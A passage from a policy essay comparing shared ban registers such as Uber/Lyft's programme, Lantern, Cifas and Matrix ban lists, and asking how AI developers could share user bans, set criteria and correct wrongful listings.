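If Uber removed a driver over an alleged sexual assault, he could carry on working for Lyft. Background checks might not reveal the problem, because victims often don't report sexual assault. In March 2021 the companies launched the Industry Sharing Safety Program, which Uber's chief legal officer announced in *Sharing to Build a Safer Industry* (West, 2021). It covers drivers and delivery people removed for a fatal physical assault or for any of the five most serious kinds of sexual misconduct in a shared classification. CNN's *Uber, Lyft to share names of drivers deactivated over sexual assault* reports that the five kinds range from non-consensual kissing of a non-sexual body part to rape, and that the companies also shared past cases.

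HireRight, a background-check company, collects the records, matches them and passes on the results. According to Fortune (2021), the companies used a third party to address potential legal concerns about competitors sharing such information. As a consumer reporting agency, HireRight has duties that the companies might have avoided by exchanging records directly. But the arrangement means they don't have to discuss individual drivers with each other, and a driver can presumably dispute a wrong entry with HireRight. West's announcement doesn't describe any other way to appeal.

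A company can list a driver only if it removed him for one of the six reasons and meets the programme's expectations on accuracy. The shared classification helps both companies categorise an allegation the same way, but it doesn't help them decide whether it is true. The announcement doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

It also doesn't say that a company must refuse a driver the other has listed. That may not matter much when the accusation is serious. Few companies would knowingly hire someone a rival had removed for rape, so even an advisory record would work like a joint ban.

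There are no known public figures on how many drivers the programme has stopped. The list is probably short, since West put serious incidents at less than one in 100,000 trips. HireRight's help page *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?* still described the programme in 2026.

Uber and Lyft have two advantages over AI developers. They know who their drivers are because they screen them, and they protect their own passengers when they refuse a dangerous driver.

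### How Lantern shares signs of child exploitation

The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had 31 members, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Meta and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, use Lantern, but the report's examples involve services such as Facebook and Xbox.

Members share "signals", which can be web links, digital fingerprints of files, keywords or account details. Before uploading a signal, staff must manually confirm that it relates to a breach of their company's rules on child exploitation and label the type of harm. A company that receives the signal must investigate on its own service and find a breach of its own rules before acting. In 2025, 22 members looked up signals through Lantern's user interface, while only five connected their software directly to Lantern.

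In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find and close 18 accounts with suspected links to the trade. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as suspicious without Meta's information. Police later said Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

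Even so, Lantern is mostly not a register of banned users. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, of which only 6,941 (0.7%) were account details. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* put the previous year's figure at 52,761 (18%). The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline and is encouraging companies to share several details about each offender. This gives other members more chances to find a match, but if one matching detail is enough, it also makes them more likely to match the wrong person.

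A small pilot in 2024 came closer to sharing ban records. One company noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts and telling people to contact them under particular usernames on a second company's service. It sent those usernames to the second company, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. This is encouraging, but conditions were unusually good because the offenders had advertised where to find them. The second company took no action on the rest, even though the first had confirmed them. Some of those people may have done nothing wrong on the second service or left too little evidence there.

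The programme's overall results are harder to interpret. Ten companies reported acting against 102,082 accounts in 2024, while 26 companies reported acting against about 31,500 in 2025. The Tech Coalition says that changes in how members use signals and count results affect the figures, and that some members don't yet report everything. The totals exclude action by the company that uploaded the signal, but they don't show how many offenders the other companies would have caught without it.

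### What could go wrong with a Lantern signal

Before launching Lantern, the Tech Coalition commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to look for risks. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that several companies might ban an innocent person because of one mistaken signal. Companies that receive a signal can't see the context of a message, and ideas of what counts as grooming vary. BSR was particularly worried about LGBTQ people, whom political opponents have accused of grooming children merely for discussing sexuality or gender.

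BSR also found that most participants reviewed signals by hand, but others might act on them automatically. Lantern's rules forbid automatic action, and the Tech Coalition can remove members that break its rules. One company left after failing to meet the compliance requirements in 2024, though the Tech Coalition doesn't say which ones.

Someone who loses an account has to appeal to the company that closed it. Lantern's members must have an appeals process and a way to remove signals that no longer belong there, but only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. If Discord bans a user after receiving a signal from Meta, the user may not know that the signal exists. BSR warned that companies might not explain their decisions well enough for users to appeal, or might be slow to delete erroneous signals.

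Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account details. Some had reached the end of their permitted storage period and others no longer met the rules, but the Tech Coalition doesn't publish separate figures for the two groups. It keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, which protects the people concerned but makes errors hard to count.

### Cifas and its test for filing a fraud marker

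Cifas, a British non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database for nearly 800 members, including competing banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms companies. It is the closest of these schemes to the ban register that AI developers might build. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* sets four conditions for filing a case, often called a marker:

- The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
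- The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
- The conduct fits one of the database's defined case types.
- The member has rejected, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it had to provide the product or the person had already received its full benefit.

Members must file their own cases to benefit from other members' data, and must report everyone involved who meets the standard. These rules discourage companies from reading others' records while withholding their own.

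Members also list victims of identity theft in the database to protect them, and must clearly distinguish them from suspects. An AI register could do the same for customers whose API keys hackers have stolen. Other companies could then watch for misuse of those customers' details without treating the customers as the hackers.

Entries can include someone's name, address, date of birth, financial and employment information, identity documents and internet address. Cifas can keep entries for up to six years, according to its *Information for consumers*.

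Members filed more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for that period. Cifas's *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) also credits Cifas's products and services with helping businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in losses in 2025. That is the organisation's own estimate, and it doesn't separate the database's contribution from that of its other services.

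Each member decides how to respond to a marker. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094969*, an ombudsman explained that, under Cifas's guidance, a marker should lead to extra checks, not an automatic refusal. But Lipson reported in *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, that many firms are likely to reject a customer with a marker. Someone with a wrongful marker may be unable to get a bank account, a mortgage or a phone contract for six years.

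### When a marker is wrong

Customers learn in advance that a company may share their data, but Lipson found that the company doesn't have to tell them when it files a marker. They may find out only after other firms turn them down.

Mr A, the complainant in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4993723*, asked Cifas for his data after a bank refused him finance. In February 2024 he discovered that a different lender had accused him of lying on an application a year earlier. The lender rejected his complaint. It admitted a recording error and agreed to remove the Cifas marker only when the ombudsman's office asked for its evidence.

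Mr G applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*. The bank declined the application and filed a marker. When he complained, it said he would have to visit a branch with identification before it would investigate, which he didn't want to do. Santander later accepted that the application was genuine. An investigator recommended that the bank remove the marker and pay him £200.

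Lipson describes other mistakes. One bank hadn't considered whether its customer was a victim of identity theft, and another filed a marker without enough evidence that a woman had knowingly taken part in fraud. Tim Thomas, a lawyer who represents people in such disputes, said scammers sometimes falsely accuse small businesses of fraud to get refunds and keep the goods. He also described "a degree of racial profiling" of Nigerian clients whose legitimate business money had passed through informal networks. One of his clients needed two years to get an entry removed.

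Anyone who wants to challenge a marker must first get a copy of their data and complain to the firm that filed the marker. If that fails, Cifas will review the case, according to its *Complaints Form*. The person can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell a financial firm to put things right and pay compensation. The service can't hear complaints against the database operator, according to its *Fraud markers*. Thomas said the only remaining option was to sue, which is extremely expensive.

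The ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and upheld 31% of complaints of this kind. At that rate, about 358 of the 1,155 would have succeeded. Cifas told Lipson that the number of overturned cases was extremely low compared with the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. The estimated 358 is less than one in 1,100 of those cases.

But many of those 409,000 cases concerned stolen identities, and the victims had little reason to complain. Members also recorded 70,000 markers for "misuse of facility", meaning that someone had allegedly misused their own account. 358 is about one for every 200 of those markers, but this probably exaggerates the rate because people also dispute other kinds of marker, as Mr A and Mr G did. Neither ratio measures how many markers are wrong, since some people never discover theirs and others give up.

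The share of complaints upheld also varies by firm. The ombudsman disagreed with TSB in more than half of the bank's disputes over Cifas markers in both 2018–19 and 2019–20, according to Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts*. TSB replied that mistakes were highly exceptional and that its results were improving.

Cifas upheld 13% of the 109 complaints it reviewed in 2016, according to Cifas's *Consumer Affairs*. The ombudsman's higher rate of 31% suggests that people benefit from being able to complain to someone outside Cifas. It doesn't prove that Cifas is more lenient towards its members, because the two figures cover different years and complaints.

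### Sharing bans between chat rooms

On Matrix, a ban list is a chat room that stores rules. Each rule names a user, a server or another room and recommends an action, usually a ban. The technical standard, Matrix's *Moderation policies*, deliberately lets each subscriber decide what to do with a rule. Anyone can start a list based on any criterion, and the original proposal, Matrix's *Moderation policy rooms*, gives the example of someone who thinks birthday cake is undesirable.

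When a moderator's bot "watches" a list, it automatically blocks everyone on the list from the moderator's rooms, according to Asgard.chat's *Subscribing to policy lists*. The guide recommends a list where Matrix users jointly record spam and scam accounts. When a moderator bans someone from one room by hand, a bot called Draupnir can prompt the moderator to add the person to a list, which extends the ban to all the rooms the bot protects.

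Reversing a ban is harder because, when a moderator unbans someone, Draupnir removes the matching entries only from lists it has permission to edit, as Draupnir's *Managing users* explains. The user has to ask the owners of any other lists to remove theirs. Moderators using an older bot, Mjolnir, could not unban some users because it assumed that every program labelled its stored bans the same way and missed those with different labels, according to the Draupnir project.

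Listing users can't stop them from opening new accounts. In 2025 the foundation behind Matrix started testing servers that check messages before they reach a room, which helps against spammers nobody has listed yet. *Introducing policy servers* (2025) presents these servers as an extra layer of protection alongside moderation bots.

Twitch, Amazon's live-video site, has a simpler version called Shared Ban Info. Channels can exchange their bans, and moderators then see a warning when someone banned from one channel chats in another. Twitch runs all the accounts, so it can recognise the same account in every channel without sending personal data to a competitor, but AI developers have no common owner that could do this.

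### Whether the schemes share a design

| Scheme | Operator | What they share | Requirement for listing | Who acts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fediverse blocklists | Volunteers and non-profits | Mostly server names | Enough source instances block the server, or the operator's judgement | Each administrator, sometimes through automatic imports | To the operator or the instances that blocked the server |
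| Uber and Lyft | HireRight | Removed drivers | Removal for one of six serious reasons | Apparently each company | Probably a dispute with HireRight |
| Lantern | Tech Coalition | Mostly links and file fingerprints | A breach of child-safety rules that staff have confirmed | Each company, after its own investigation | To the company that closed the account |
| Cifas | Cifas | Suspected fraudsters and victims | Four conditions, including clear evidence | Each member | To the firm that filed it, then Cifas or the ombudsman |
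| Matrix policy lists | Anyone | Users, servers and rooms | Whatever the list's owner decides | Usually each community's bot | To the list's owner |

All three company schemes have a separate operator and written rules for members, but their scope varies. The Uber and Lyft scheme and the Tech Coalition's each concentrate on a few very serious harms, while Cifas covers fraud in many industries. A Dutch register probably couldn't do the same. How broad a register can be may depend mostly on what the law allows.

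Human review is also less consistent than the rules suggest. Lantern requires it and Cifas's guidance recommends it, but BSR and Lipson both questioned whether companies always take the time. Matrix bots block people without any review, and anyone can start a list. The Matrix lists are still in use despite this, probably because someone listed by mistake usually loses access to a few chat rooms rather than a bank account.

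It would be easy to conclude that AI developers need a separate operator because all three company schemes have one. But failed schemes are much less likely to leave public records, and their lawyers may have recommended the same thing. Suppose companies had tried 20 such schemes, 18 of them with separate operators, and only three had survived. If the operator made no difference to survival, the chance that all three survivors would have one is still

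(18 × 17 × 16) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 72%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how little we can conclude from three survivors. Backing from an outside organisation isn't enough on its own either, since the fediverse's FSEP project had it and still stalled.

Survival is also a poor measure of whether a scheme treats people fairly. Of the schemes in the table, Cifas has the best-documented mistakes, partly because its members' customers can complain to an ombudsman that publishes its decisions. Someone who loses an account after a mistaken Lantern signal might never learn that the signal existed, and the mistake probably wouldn't appear in any figures.

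## Who would set the criteria and correct mistakes?

Cifas publishes its conditions for listing people, and someone a bank wrongly lists can eventually take the case to an ombudsman. The fediverse has no common rulebook and nobody who can overrule a bad listing. Administrators can choose among rival lists and override any entry on their own instance, operators publish their criteria, and members of a blocked instance can move to another, which partly makes up for these gaps.

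Like fediverse servers, AI developers have no common authority over bans. But there are only a few leading developers, their evidence is private, and a user who loses access to all of them has no equivalent service to move to.

### What stands in for an authority

Rival lists are easy to start on the fediverse. A volunteer who finds Seirdy's list too strict can look at the same public posts and publish a shorter list, and administrators who agree can switch to it.

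A rival list of banned AI users would have to start from bans made by the same few companies, because only they have seen the conversations. Its operator could leave out entries that looked weak, but could not tell when a detailed, confidently worded entry was wrong. Hacking is a partial exception, since security firms sometimes investigate attacks themselves.

Local override looks easier to copy, because any developer could ignore an entry and accept the customer. The trouble is that it would rarely have a reason to. Suppose a listed woman wants a $20 subscription and would keep it for two years, which brings in $480. If there is one chance in 10,000 that she will do something that costs the developer $10 million in damages and legal fees, the expected cost is

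$10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $1,000.

The developer would refuse her even though 9,999 out of 10,000 people like her would cause no such loss. If a firm spends $1 million a year on the API, the same risk is trivial by comparison, and the developer could easily afford to investigate the entry. These numbers are invented, but I expect developers would override mistakes about large customers much more often than mistakes about individuals.

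AI developers already publish criteria in their usage policies. On the fediverse, an administrator can sometimes compare an operator's criteria with the receipts, or evidence, for a listing. The moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted more of this, and suggested putting receipts in blocklist comments and adding filters for different categories of abuse. AI developers could provide such filters but could seldom share receipts.

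Innocent people on the fediverse can get around a block by moving, because a blocklist names their server and not them. If other instances block Birch, a member who has done nothing wrong can open an account elsewhere and talk to the same friends. A ban record is meant to stop a fraudster from moving between developers in this way, and it would stop a wrongly banned user too. At best, that user could fall back on an open-weight model.

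### What a shared label would hide

A label such as "child exploitation" or "election misuse" is useful only if developers mean roughly the same thing by it. They mostly agree on child exploitation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both prohibit abuse images, including AI-generated ones, as well as grooming, sextortion and sexual role-play involving minors. SpaceXSI (2026), as Grok's developer calls itself in its current policy, prohibits sexualising or exploiting children. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation.

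The evidence is also unusually easy to compare. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from hash matching against known abuse images. Another developer could trust a ban record based on such a match without reading a conversation.

Even here, a broader label would cause confusion. OpenAI's rules on keeping young people safe also forbid promoting unhealthy diets or dangerous challenges to minors. If OpenAI listed someone under "child safety", another company couldn't tell whether the person had shared abuse images or promoted an unhealthy diet to teenagers.

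Developers disagree much more about political campaigning. OpenAI bans campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write emails for different groups of voters, even if someone checks each email first.

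Anthropic's rules are mostly about deception, such as fake endorsements and automated messages that hide their artificial origin. On 12 November 2026, Anthropic dropped its ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). SpaceXSI has no general rule on campaigning.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
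|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a child | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A fake endorsement from a real politician | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Truthful campaign emails for different groups of voters, openly written by AI | Prohibited | No specific ban | No specific ban |

An entry for "election misuse" could refer to either of the last two rows. A developer that refused everyone with this label would in effect enforce OpenAI's policy on its own customers.

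Policies also change. Anthropic could have banned a campaign consultant in October 2026 for something it allowed by December. An entry should therefore identify the exact rule and policy version. Developers should withdraw entries based on rules they have dropped, unless the conduct still breaks another rule.

The standard of proof can change too. Anthropic's previous policy provided for action if it learned that a user had violated the rules, but under the new one it can act "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. The new wording also adds warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, so it may lead to milder treatment. But a developer that reads "banned by Anthropic" can no longer assume that Anthropic was sure the user had violated the rules.

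### How many bans are wrong?

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The figures for January to June 2026 are far higher than those for earlier periods:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
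| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's reports from 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 show fairly stable rates for the first three periods. Then bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its detection software may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at admitting them.

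The 0.37% figure counts only mistakes that somebody appealed and Anthropic then recognised, so it is not the overall error rate. The 11.4 million bans may also include many throwaway accounts that scammers or proxy services opened in bulk. Such accounts would lower the share of reversals, because their owners have little reason to appeal. If they made up 10 million of the bans, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the rest.

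The 10.6% isn't the error rate either, because people who appeal aren't typical of all banned users. Someone who did nothing wrong is probably more likely to appeal than someone who knows why the company banned them. A reversal can also be a second chance for someone who did break the rules, and some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the number of wrong bans is

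wrong bans = reversals ÷ (a × r),

where a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and r is the share of their appeals that succeed. Anthropic doesn't publish either number, and perhaps can't know them. With 42,000 reversals, different guesses give very different answers:

| a | r | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
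| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

In the last row, the error rate is higher than the share of appeals that succeed, so 10.6% isn't an upper limit. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. Any developer that wants rivals to act on its bans should do this first.

If three other developers automatically adopted Anthropic's bans, each wrong ban would become four exclusions. The 42,000 mistakes that Anthropic corrected would have caused 168,000 exclusions, and the middle guess of 300,000 wrong bans would mean 1.2 million. These totals somewhat overstate the harm, because many people use only one service and would never notice the other three refusals.

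Correcting a mistake also becomes less reliable. If each of the three developers processes 95% of retractions, the chance that all three restore a person's access is 0.95³, or about 86%. Roughly 6,000 of the 42,000 people would win their appeal but still be refused by at least one developer.

The danger is greater when all four companies adopt each other's bans. Suppose each wrongly bans one in 1,000 of its users every year, independently of the others. Someone who uses all four services would have about one chance in a trillion of losing all of them in the same year by mistake. If any company's ban applies everywhere, that becomes

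1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.4%,

or about one in 250. The error rate is invented and real mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, but no plausible correction would make these two risks similar.

### Four ways to run a register

The main options for setting a ban register's criteria and correcting its mistakes differ in who sees the evidence, who hears appeals and whom a wrongly listed person could sue.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who hears appeals | Who can be sued |
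|---|---|---|---|
| Competing advisory lists | Normally only the developer that banned the user | That developer, then each list's operator | The developer, and perhaps the operators |
| Industry body | The body's staff, if members may lawfully show them | Probably a panel that members appoint | The body, and its members if they agreed to refuse people |
| Independent operator | The operator's reviewers, when someone disputes an entry | The developer, then the operator or an ombudsman | The operator and the developer |
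| Regulator | Officials, with a legal order where necessary | The regulator, then a court | The regulator, usually to overturn a decision, and the developer for a false report |

Competing advisory lists would be the closest match to how the fediverse shares blocklists. No single operator could shut a person out of every service, and a developer could stop using a list that had too many errors. But a listed person might have to persuade five separate operators to remove her, none of whom had seen her conversations. In the United States, an operator that only republished developers' entries could try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many lawsuits over what others write. If that defense succeeded, she might be able to sue only the developer that wrote the entry.

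An industry body could write one set of definitions and check that members followed them. But its members would have to judge whether their competitors had treated a customer fairly, which is particularly awkward if the customer is building a rival model. Members might also be reluctant to overrule each other because they expect the same treatment in return.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

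Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning an industry body, though not for this purpose. They were discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the work was under way, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

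Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its expected tasks as setting standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The list doesn't include sharing information about banned users, and the companies have not explained how the body would enforce anything.

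Its membership is also undecided. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta and many developers of open models aren't expected to join the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

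The companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA runs something like a ban register, since it can bar a broker from working for any of its member firms and publishes brokers' disciplinary records. But a broker who loses an appeal within FINRA can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and then to a federal court. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, their body would lack FINRA's system of outside appeals, which a wrongly listed person would need most.

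FINRA also disciplines people who work in the industry and have registered with it. A shared ban record would affect AI developers' customers, who have not registered with the organisation that lists them and may never have heard of it. The planned authority could still help without running the register, by agreeing on definitions of a few serious offences or certifying auditors to check random samples of each developer's bans.

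### An operator or a regulator

An independent operator would have less to gain from keeping a competitor on the list. HireRight and Cifas already do similar work, and American law would probably require such an operator to investigate disputes. The operator could also solve part of the evidence problem, because people who appeal can consent to its reviewers reading their conversations. The reviewers wouldn't need to see anything about people who don't appeal.

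The main difficulty is the amount of work. Anthropic alone received 398,000 appeals in six months. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 133,000 hours, or nearly 150 full-time reviewers working 900 hours each. Developers should therefore hear appeals first. If 5% of the 356,000 appeals that didn't lead to a reversal went on to the operator, and each took two hours, about 40 reviewers could handle them. A register limited to a few serious offences would need far fewer reviewers.

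The developers would probably pay these reviewers, so an operator that often overturned a large developer's entries might fear losing its contract. Publishing how often it overturned each developer's bans would make such pressure easier to notice. The developers' own reversal rates would be a poor substitute, because a developer can lower its rate by rejecting more appeals.

A regulator could demand evidence and force every developer to correct a mistake. In the US, it would also have constitutional duties that a private register doesn't. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had put up notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman for a year, because of her alleged drinking. The US Supreme Court held that this violated her right to due process because she had received no notice or hearing. An American agency that told every AI developer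 to refuse someone would probably have to give that person a chance to respond.

There are good reasons not to let a government decide who may use AI, even if it holds hearings. An official could define "extremism" broadly enough to cover political opponents, and a wrongful listing would apply everywhere at once. Free speech law would restrict this in the United States, but not in every country where the developers operate.

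A regulator could instead supervise appeals without choosing who goes on the list. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar arrangement for online platforms. Users can take disputes over suspended accounts to certified outside bodies, although the decisions aren't binding. The Act applies to some features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the detection and user reporting systems for those features. It's unclear how far the Act covers ordinary chatbot accounts.

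I think a register of AI bans should divide the work much as Britain does for fraud markers. Developers would file entries, an independent operator would check them, and a separate ombudsman could order corrections. The ombudsman would need power over the operator as well as the developers, which the Financial Ombudsman Service doesn't have over Cifas. A single decision could then remove an entry from the register and require every developer that had relied on it to reconsider the person's case.
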